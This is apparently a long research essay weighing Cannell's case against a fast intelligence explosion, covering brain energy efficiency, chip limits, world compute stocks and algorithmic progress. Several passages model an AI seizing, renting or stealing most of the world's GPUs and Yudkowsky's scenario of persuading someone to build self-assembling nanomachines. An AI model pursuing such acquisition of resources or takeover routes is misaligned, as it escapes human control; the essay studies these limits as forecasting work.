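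The coaxial cable example shows that the energy used by wiring on chips comes from engineering constraints, as spxtr concluded, and that its agreement with Cannell's formula was probably a coincidence. The example doesn't show how to build a better chip, because a coaxial cable is much too thick to run between transistors.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced prizes of $150 each for DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil. Erdil had suggested testing the model on a cable. Cannell put up part of the prize money. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, was now "much more skeptical" and thought the wire model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The organiser judged as a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments rather than for being right.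 The cable calculation is more persuasive than the prize because anyone can check it.

### Could a machine avoid the limit?

A reversible computer would avoid the Landauer limit by never erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs of bits, and the gate has lost the record of which one it was. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its input from its output, so it loses no information and in principle doesn't need to release any heat.

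Cannell writes that reversible circuits are slower, larger, more complicated and more sensitive to noise than conventional ones, and that engineers have not solved the problem of synchronizing their parts. Light can carry signals with very little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the short connections within a chip. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reports that statistical physicists pay little attention to reversible computation because they regard it as a non-starter. In 2023 Cannell described the field as essentially one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

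This makes it unlikely that an AI could obtain reversible hardware in the first days of an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about what AI could achieve over years of research. Only a handful of researchers have worked in the field, so the lack of progress so far could mean that it is hopeless or that it has been neglected.

The Landauer limit falls with temperature, but refrigerating a computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit at that limit. At 31 K, a tenth of body temperature, erasing a bit releases a tenth as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator would use nine times that much energy to move the heat back into warm surroundings, which brings the total back to what it was without cooling. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggested using a naturally cold place instead, and estimated a gain of about 35% in Antarctica. Cold could help more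 in other ways, such as by making superconducting wires possible. DaemonicSigil notes that some materials already superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell also argues that heat prevents the brain from being much smaller. A brain a tenth as wide with the same power output would have a hundredth of the surface area and would settle at around 1,180 K. But the formula behind this figure assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation, whereas brains pass heat to the blood and chips pass it to a coolant. One of Cannell's commenters calculated that the brain's normal blood supply could carry away about 160 watts while warming by about 3 °C. The commenter estimated that the brain produces about 20 watts, so it isn't close to overheating.

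### How much room is left in chips?

For decades, chips improved mainly because manufacturers made transistors smaller. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smaller transistors were cheaper and used less energy each time they switched.

In 2023 Cannell gave figures for the manufacturing process behind Nvidia's best chips, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work:

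| | 2023 chips | Estimated practical limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square centimetre | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 50 times |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 times |

Taken together, the two rows imply that a chip with fifty times as many transistors in the same area, each using 2.5 times less energy, would give off twenty times as much heat. Most of the transistors would have to stay switched off at any moment, or the chip would need extreme cooling.

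The practical limit in the second row is about 700 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, so chips, like brains, can be near the limits of their technology but far from the limits of physics. Cannell makes a fair point that if the brain were a million times less efficient than a practical machine could be, it would be surprising for miniaturisation to run out while the brain still used less energy than chips of similar power. But that is evidence about silicon, the only technology that industry has developed so intensively.

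Moving data takes far more energy than switching transistors. Cannell estimates that a chip could perform one low-precision operation with about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, but that fetching one bit from memory a centimetre away takes about 10⁻¹² joules, a thousand times as much. A 4-bit number fetched from that distance would have to be used in thousands of operations before the arithmetic took more energy than fetching it.

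Large neural networks use a lot of energy moving data. *Brain Efficiency* considers a network with as many connections as the brain. Storing the connection strengths takes about 10¹⁵ bits, and moving them all three centimetres from memory to processor takes about 3,000 joules. Doing so a hundred times a second, roughly the pace of neurons, takes 300 kilowatts. The brain runs on 10 watts partly because each synapse stores its strength where it is used. An engineer could copy this arrangement, so the energy needed to move data limits present chip designs more than chips in general.

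The energy needed to move data also helps explain why a whole chip uses so much more energy than its arithmetic requires. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 700 times Cannell's figure for a single operation. Some of the difference arises because the H100 reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers, while Cannell had 4-bit numbers in mind.

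### Dettmers and Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a general case against further progress based on the difficulty of moving data. Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily make a chip that does arithmetic extremely fast, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough for the chip to be useful.

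On this account, GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Dettmers helped develop the low-precision methods, and thinks any further changes will bring trade-offs rather than clear gains. Linear gains in AI performance require exponentially more computation. Exponential improvement in GPUs used to offset the cost, and without it costs rise exponentially too. In December 2025 Dettmers estimated that this kind of scaling had one or perhaps two years left.

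The point about precision is hard to dispute, since going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and two more would reach a single bit. The wider conclusion is less secure. Improvements that each work only once can sustain progress for a long time if designers keep finding new ones, and Dettmers's list covers seven years of them. Dettmers also warns that advances in software could turn large stocks of hardware into a liability. If so, progress in AI would not have to stop when hardware gains do.

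Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the AI company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that models often use less than 10% when answering users. Fu adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest chips or clusters of more than 100,000 of them.

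These figures also limit the possible gain. Going from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster, and going from below 10% to 100% would make it more than ten times faster. Nobody will reach 100%, partly because chips spend much of their idle time waiting for data, which is Dettmers's complaint. The two positions are therefore closer than the essays' titles suggest. Their debate on the MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), presents the same contrast between the burden of memory movement and the performance that better software could recover.

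Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives a bolder estimate in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn many twofold gains into a hundredfold one. This estimate deserves less weight than the utilisation figures, because it would require six or seven separate doublings and comes from an investor's podcast. Even a hundredfold gain would cover only two of the six orders of magnitude needed to reach a factor of a million.

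### The bet that never happened

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell published the essays, doubted in 2023 that the end of miniaturisation mattered much. AI developers care about how much computation a dollar buys, and smaller transistors are only one way to increase it. Habryka offered Cannell a $1,000 bet at even odds that computation per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for the next six years, a gain of at least fourfold by spring 2029.

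Cannell was interested, but first wanted to agree on which operations, chips and prices would count. They never made the bet. When another reader later asked about it, Cannell said that the H100 offered almost no more computation per dollar than its predecessor, the A100, because its price had risen as fast as its speed. So taking the bet would have been wise if it had covered only the flagship chips developers were using to train models. But Cannell also expected computation per dollar to keep improving somewhat after Moore's law ended.

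One generation of chips is weak evidence for either side. The price of a scarce chip depends on demand as well as production cost, so a high price doesn't show that engineers have reached a limit. Dettmers's judgement that price-performance peaked around 2018 supports Cannell, though it excludes the later features that Habryka's measure might have counted. On Habryka's terms, the bet would still have more than two years to run.

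### Why not build a bigger machine?

Even if Cannell is right that no practical computer can do much better than the brain per watt, a computer can use as much power as its owner can supply, while a brain is limited to the energy a person gets from food. A commenter, Vaniver, argued similarly that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Habryka made the same point with the example of a brain the size of a factory.

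The arithmetic favours this objection. A typical large power plant produces a gigawatt, enough for 100 million brains at 10 watts each. Cannell accepts that a gigawatt could run that many AIs on future hardware as efficient as the brain. Even *Brain Efficiency* predicts that the world could eventually support up to a trillion brain-scale AIs. An AI also doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency to be useful. In the discussion of the prize for checking Cannell's work, one commenter considered a server that performed like a brain but used a thousand times the power. It would draw 10 to 20 kilowatts, which costs a dollar or two an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

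More power could also make computers faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-like computer running a million times faster than a brain would need about 10 megawatts. If it were the size of a skull, it would become hotter than the surface of the sun, so it would have to be larger. Its wires would then be longer, which would use more energy and slow it down. But 10 megawatts is only 1% of that power plant's output.

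Cannell answers that power and money still set limits. In 2023 a gigawatt could run about a million GPUs, 50 to 100 times as many as OpenAI was thought to have used for GPT-4. A data centre of that size would have cost more than $100 billion. Cannell doubted that the resulting AI could easily overpower humanity. In Cannell's view, energy was not an especially tight constraint on the first human-level AI but would be for a superintelligence, which by definition would need a great deal of computation.

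Habryka claimed at one point that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude were available without any gain in efficiency. The upper end of that range is impossible on Earth, because all the sunlight that reaches the planet carries about 10¹⁷ watts, only 16 orders of magnitude more than a brain uses. But foom as Cannell describes it needs only about six orders of magnitude.

The computation needed for training is a better reason to doubt the factory-sized brain. Under the standard rule for large language models, a model with 10,000 times as many connections also needs about 10,000 times as much data, so training it takes 100 million times the computation. A commenter on Cannell's first essay assumed that human-level AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A model 10,000 times larger would then take 10³⁶, more than all the computation humanity has ever had available. This argument doesn't rule out running many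 copies of a human-level model, since copies need no further training.

Habryka concluded that the bottleneck is GPU production, not energy. Cannell largely accepted this for the near term, and replied that producing, renting or stealing enough GPUs would take far too long for foom. That may be true, but it is an argument about supply and doesn't depend on the Landauer limit.

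## How quickly could an AI get more computing power?

An AI that designs a better successor still has to train it, so the length of each round of self-improvement depends on how much computation the training takes and how many chips the AI can get. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell counted the chips that existed in 2023 and calculated how far an AI could get in a week if it controlled all of them.

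### The bound as Cannell stated it

Nvidia dominated the market in 2023 and was selling a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. They lose their value within a few years, so Cannell put the world's useful stock at under a million. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, and with about 600,000 seconds in a week, the total is:

10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 6 × 10⁵ seconds = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Cannell also needed the training compute of a human-level AI, which he estimates from the brain. The brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, perhaps equivalent to 10¹⁶ FLOP on a chip, and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Multiplying each rate by the learning time gives a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Cannell raises this to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, mainly because GPUs are slow at fetching numbers from memory. He then assumes that each level above human needs ten times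 more.

Cannell concludes correctly that if human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP, all the world's chips couldn't quite produce the next level in a week. That level would take 10²⁷ FLOP, or nearly 12 days. If human-level AI takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, two further levels would fit in the week, rather than the three Cannell suggests as possible. The first would take under three hours, the second 28 hours and the third another 12 days. Three training runs would fit if one of them repeated the human-level model. Correcting the count to two levels slightly strengthens Cannell's case.

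Even two levels would require an unlikely combination of circumstances. The AI would have to get hold of most of the world's GPUs for at least a day, when only about 10% were available to rent. It would need a much better design than rival teams had. The computation needed to train a human-level AI would have to be at the low end of the range. Training would also have to work well across chips scattered around the world; otherwise, the usable computation would shrink by a factor of 10 to 100.

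### The same calculation for 2026

The world now has far more chips. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip to a number of Nvidia H100s based on how many 8-bit operations it can perform. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year. Figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply about 44 million by July 2026, though they may include sites still under construction. A reasonable round number for December 2026 is 40 million. At Cannell's 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these could perform 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a week, forty times the 2023 figure.

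| Training compute of human-level AI (FLOP) | Further levels in a week, 2023 chips | Further levels in a week, 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 2 |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 1 |

The entries for 2026 would stay the same even if the stock were 50% larger or a third smaller. But if training used only 20% of the chips' capacity, as Fu reports for many leading runs, every number in the last column would fall by one.

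So if training a human-level AI still takes the same amount of compute, the bound is one or two levels weaker than it was. The result changes if the first such AI takes as much compute to train as the leading models of its day. In 2023 the world's chips could have repeated GPT-4's training run 60 times in a week. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that growth had continued from GPT-4's release to the end of 2026, a leading model would take between 2 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The world's chips could then train only about 6 to 13 such models in a week, and the bound would be tighter than in 2023. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and this extrapolation may be much too high. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the world's chips could train 240 in a week, and the bound has loosened fourfold.

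The clearest change is in how many chips a single developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, each more than Cannell's estimate for the whole world. At full speed, OpenAI's chips could have performed 10²⁷ FLOP in just under a week, although about half of them were in use serving customers. An AI at one of these companies wouldn't have to rent or steal chips to get the computing power that Cannell thought would require control of the world's supply.

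The condition about scattered chips has also become easier to meet, because individual data centres have grown. According to Epoch AI, the largest had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the maximum has doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would have passed a million in mid-2026.

A developer that already has a large share of the world's computing power can gain little by taking the rest. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of all running AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking all the rest would have given it at most ten times as many. Foom in Cannell's sense needs a factor of around a million. The other chips would also be hard to get, since Epoch AI finds that five companies own 71% of them. Cannell estimated that renting every flagship GPU in 2023 would cost over $1 million an hour. At the same price per chip, renting 40 million chips would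 cost almost $1 billion a day.

### How long does new hardware take?

Beyond that factor of ten, an AI would need chips that nobody has made yet. The delays differ greatly from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Installing chips after delivery | Weeks, down from about three months in early 2025 |
| Bringing new technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips | Many months |
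| Building a large data centre | Just over a year to 3.6 years |
| Building a chip factory | Years |

The installation times come from the cloud company CoreWeave, as reported by Epoch AI, and the range for data centres comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Europe is likely to be slower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to build much more capacity, most of it would come online in 2030 or 2031.

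Chip design is the quickest part of chip production to change. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas better machines for printing circuits have to be built and installed before factories can use them. New factories take much longer. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

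Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) tracks the supply of three parts of a finished AI chip: the silicon wafers that hold the processors, the stacks of fast memory beside them, and the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory. A shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips, so doubling the supply of processors alone might add very little. The chips also need electricity to run. Epoch AI puts the capacity of 99 AI data centres at 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Doubling that capacity would take about twenty more large power plants.

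These delays overlap, because companies order parts and build sites in advance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice Cannell's estimate for the whole world. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase. But nobody can repeat such a jump at will, because it depends on factories and supply contracts already in place.

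The computing power that chip manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Money may soon become a constraint too, as Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they have most of the chips, increasing their computing power fourfold a year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

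### Forethought's two hardware loops

An AI that sped up the economy might also speed up its own supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes two feedback loops that could do this. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, and make more chips.

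| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in each round | Many months | Years |
| Room for growth | 100 times with present technology, a million times in all | 100,000 times using energy captured on Earth |
| Chance that progress accelerates | 65% | 80% |

The probabilities are rough judgements that assume AI has automated all the work and ignore human obstacles such as regulation. They depend on whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. For chip technology, Forethought cites historical data in which each doubling of research inputs brought roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. The figure should be lower for research labour alone, without extra equipment, and lower still as chips approach physical limits, but it would have to fall by four fifths, to about one, before the loop stopped accelerating.

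If robots can build everything needed for chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then raises output further. Scarce raw materials could reduce these returns, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The estimate for chip technology is the more doubtful of the two, because the historical record is mostly from the decades when transistors were shrinking. The full millionfold gain would also bring chips close to the Landauer limit, far beyond what Cannell considers practical. But counting operations can understate how much chips are improving. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Dettmers saw as the bottleneck.

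The argument about robots is hard to fault once such robots exist, but Forethought acknowledges that robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. That matters because computing power has grown more from increased production than from better chips. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected better chips to multiply computing power by 1.35 a year and greater production to multiply it by 1.65.

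A self-improvement loop can accelerate and still be slow for many years. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take nearly ten years. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays in adding computing power. It thinks chip production could conceivably double every few days, since a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days. At one doubling a day, the same 100,000-fold increase would take 17 days. Forethought calls such fast doubling a theoretical limit and notes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can.

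One of Forethought's scenarios begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates until gains in computing power and software together double effective computation every few months or faster. Cannell's bound covers only the first days and weeks, so it doesn't conflict with this scenario. In another scenario, a burst of software progress comes first and produces AI that can shorten the hardware delays. The bound would then not limit the first stage of the explosion.

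### The premises of the bound

Cannell assumes that every improvement requires training a new model from scratch. A commenter on the essay objected that automated researchers would mostly adjust existing models with short training runs, known as fine-tuning, and combine them into better systems. Cannell agreed with much of this but replied that GPT-style models could still acquire new long-term knowledge only through large training runs. The commenter answered that fine-tuning also gives a model lasting knowledge.

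Forethought provides independent support for part of this premise. It expects the months needed to train a new leading model to become the main limit on software progress after the quicker improvements run out. But it also cites estimates that selected improvements made after the main training run each helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. So some large gains don't have to wait for a new model, and the bound excludes them.

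The claim that each level requires ten times more computation has weaker support. Developers have used much more computation for each generation of models, but they also had more available, so the trend doesn't show that they needed it. Cannell says that readers can substitute another factor, and that the gap between successive GPT models was closer to a hundredfold. The exact factor makes little difference to how far an AI can scale up in a week, since no single run can use more than the week's total. The bound depends much more on the assumption that better software won't reduce the computation each level needs. Cannell says the calculation leaves out software improvement and defends that assumption separately, so the bound cannot be evidence for it.

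Finally, Cannell assumes that no new manufacturing method will appear in time. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could persuade someone to mix proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which would build more advanced machines. Cannell calls such nanotechnology "probably mostly a pipe dream" and argues that living cells are already about as good as tiny robots can be. He argues that computers made from similar materials would resemble brains in vats and take years or decades to train.

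The bound requires only that nobody will have a working alternative to cells within weeks. Whether cells are near the best possible design is an open question. Existing delays in chip manufacturing support the bound without assuming anything about the limits of intelligence. An AI might be able to design a new kind of factory correctly on the first attempt, without slow experiments, but it would probably already have to be far more intelligent than any human. Nanotechnology therefore can't explain how a slightly superhuman AI would reach that level.

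## Are there large gains in AI algorithms left to find?

If an AI can't get many more chips within days or weeks, a very fast intelligence explosion has to come from software. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, because it would take a radically different design that both evolution and human researchers have missed. That design would have to be as general as present ones and far more efficient on existing chips.

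### Four premises

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Evolution and human researchers searched separately for ways to build intelligence, and both arrived at neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference.
2. A system's capability follows from its training compute.
3. Programmers soon exhaust what each generation of hardware can do.
4. Humans pulled ahead of other animals through language and culture, a transition that happens only once.

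Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in which an explanation gains credibility in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. Applying it to every possible explanation would take unlimited computation, so any real learner has to approximate it. Cannell points out that hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar solutions in several distant lineages.

But human researchers did not search independently of evolution. Artificial neural networks began as imitations of neurons, and Cannell himself calls modern systems brain-inspired in his essay. Neural networks are also a very broad family. Two of them can approximate the same inference but need vastly different amounts of computation, so evolution and researchers both arriving at neural networks is weak evidence of how much better those networks could become.

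One of Cannell's readers objected that better software can make a large difference on the same hardware, since Einstein did far more for science than an average person whose brain performed about as many operations. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit, and that the most talented people show roughly the limit of what a human brain can do. About 100 billion people have lived, yet Cannell sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

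That is fair evidence about human brains, although most of those people never had the chance to do science. It is weak evidence about designs that human genes cannot produce. The reader guessed that 500 good scientists and 100 Einsteins would outperform 1,000 good scientists, which makes each Einstein worth more than five good scientists. That advantage is less than one order of magnitude, and foom needs about six. But a developer could copy an exceptional digital researcher thousands of times. Because training is expensive, Cannell expects many copies of only a few minds, with less variety than a human community has.

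Cannell uses video games as evidence that programmers soon exhaust their hardware. Programmers such as John Carmack, who helped create Doom, quickly found the best that each new generation of machines could do, Cannell notes, and no one will ever run a modern game engine on a graphics card from 2000. In AI, developers can test this claim directly by applying new methods to the same amount of training compute as an older model used. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. It does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Researchers in 2020 were therefore far from getting the best performance possible with that much compute.

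Cannell argues that human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that people became powerful when language let knowledge outlive the individuals who discovered it. A species can acquire language only once. But writing, printing and organised science came later, and each changed how people store, spread or test knowledge without changing the brain. AI could bring another such change. A commenter on the essay observed that no human researcher can read every relevant paper, whereas AI systems could work together with far fewer limits on communication. Copies could also pool what they learn by training on one another's records. The commenter expected this to improve an organisation's research by at least several orders of magnitude before levelling off. That number is a guess, but little supports the premise that no further transition can occur. Another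 reader objected that the essay's reasoning would also have ruled out the human advantage over other animals.

The claim about training compute is true for a fixed design, since a larger training run with the same methods produces a better model by a fairly predictable amount. But Cannell accepts that the design determines whether 10²⁵ FLOP produce an intelligent system, a weather simulation or noise, so we cannot infer from the claim how much a better design would improve the result.

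Cannell adds that every year of smooth progress makes a hidden leap less likely. This is reasonable for a single leap, but many moderate gains could add up to the same total. Cannell also claims to have found potential for "a few OOM improvement here or there" (OOM means orders of magnitude), but thinks much of it is needed just to reach powerful general AI.

### How fast has software improved?

Measuring software efficiency requires comparing models released years apart, but few tests stay useful that long because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) solves this by combining the results of many tests into a single scale. Researchers can then pick a level on the scale and estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls.

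The main estimate is a sixfold gain a year. At that pace, a gain of six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, would take about 7.7 years. Epoch AI lists several other estimates, including an earlier one by Ho's team and one by the researcher Scher. The newsletter also gives its own best guess for all stages of training.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
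| Ho's team, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 12.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 7.7 |
| The newsletter's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 6.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 4.6 |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and small samples can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. One of the published estimates also assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make its growth rate up to nine times too high. Agreement between estimates may not mean much either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply costs halving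 every six to eight months, and argues that they measure three different things.

Still, every estimate in the table is far slower than foom. To gain six orders of magnitude in five days, software would have to improve more than 500 times as fast as the sixfold estimate. The record doesn't rule this out, because people did most of the research behind it. But the case for foom depends much more on AI speeding up research than on the pace so far. The newsletter gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

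The same record counts against the view that algorithms have little room to improve. If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. But Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, since the two designs look fairly similar, and suspects that better data and larger training runs account for much of the measured gain.

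### Anthropic's small training runs

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A lower loss means better predictions.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. That total includes later stages of training as well as pretraining. If GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, as Cannell estimated, these models used less than ten times as much compute more than three years later. If software improved sixfold a year, it would have improved about 530-fold over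 three and a half years. That fits Kaplan's judgement that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability.

The disclosure is evidence against Cannell's assumption that each new level of ability takes ten times more computation. It also suggests that hardware is less of a limit than it was in 2023. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the strongest models, such as those in the Fable series, may have used more than 10²⁶.

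Loss has recently fallen faster at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, more than twice as fast per month. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026.

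Loss doesn't reflect all of the progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Most published estimates of software efficiency capture gains from this stage poorly, so they may understate recent progress.

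Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, but still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A small training run may therefore depend on a great deal of computation that its FLOP total doesn't include.

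### Better data or better designs?

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that much of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* concludes from this that improvement will slow when developers run out of data, between 2028 and 2031.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public collection of text. They trained small models using different combinations of design and text, including a 2019 design with 2025 text and vice versa. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests and calculated how much computation each improvement saved.

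| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in training compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12 times | 1.51 times |
| Model design only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Data reduced the computation needed by a factor about three times as large as design did. If the two savings were fully independent, using both would reduce computation about 44-fold, but it did so only about 15-fold. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the effects of data and design explained 88% of the variation in test scores at one training budget. The smaller combined saving suggests that the gains overlap considerably when measured in computation.

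The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, ten million times less than 10²⁶. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text, and the split could be quite different at the frontier. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that design work mattered little. They suggest its main contribution was to let developers train much larger models without training breaking down.

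The result matters for Cannell's argument because the four premises are mainly about designs. Even if neural networks are the best possible design, an AI could improve its successor by training it on better text. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data (training text generated by a model). Machine-learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other fields, and an AI could do it by trying different mixtures of data and testing the results.

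But filtering a fixed collection of text can't keep bringing gains forever, and some gains from synthetic data don't improve the most capable models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the teacher first, and the method doesn't show how to surpass it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating.

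### Gains that appear only at scale

A new design may save little computation in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, with the LSTM, an older neural network that processes text one word at a time.

Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as older networks with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that comes from the switch to transformers and the later discovery that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the older networks, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across at least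 five orders of magnitude.

If the result holds, it weakens both sides' arguments. Researchers found an enormous improvement within the family of neural networks, and hardly anyone could have recognised it from small experiments. This counts against Cannell's view that little is left to discover in that family. But most of the improvement came only because developers kept enlarging their training runs. In a fast intelligence explosion, the supply of chips would be nearly fixed, so an AI that invented something like the transformer would get only the advantage available at its current scale.

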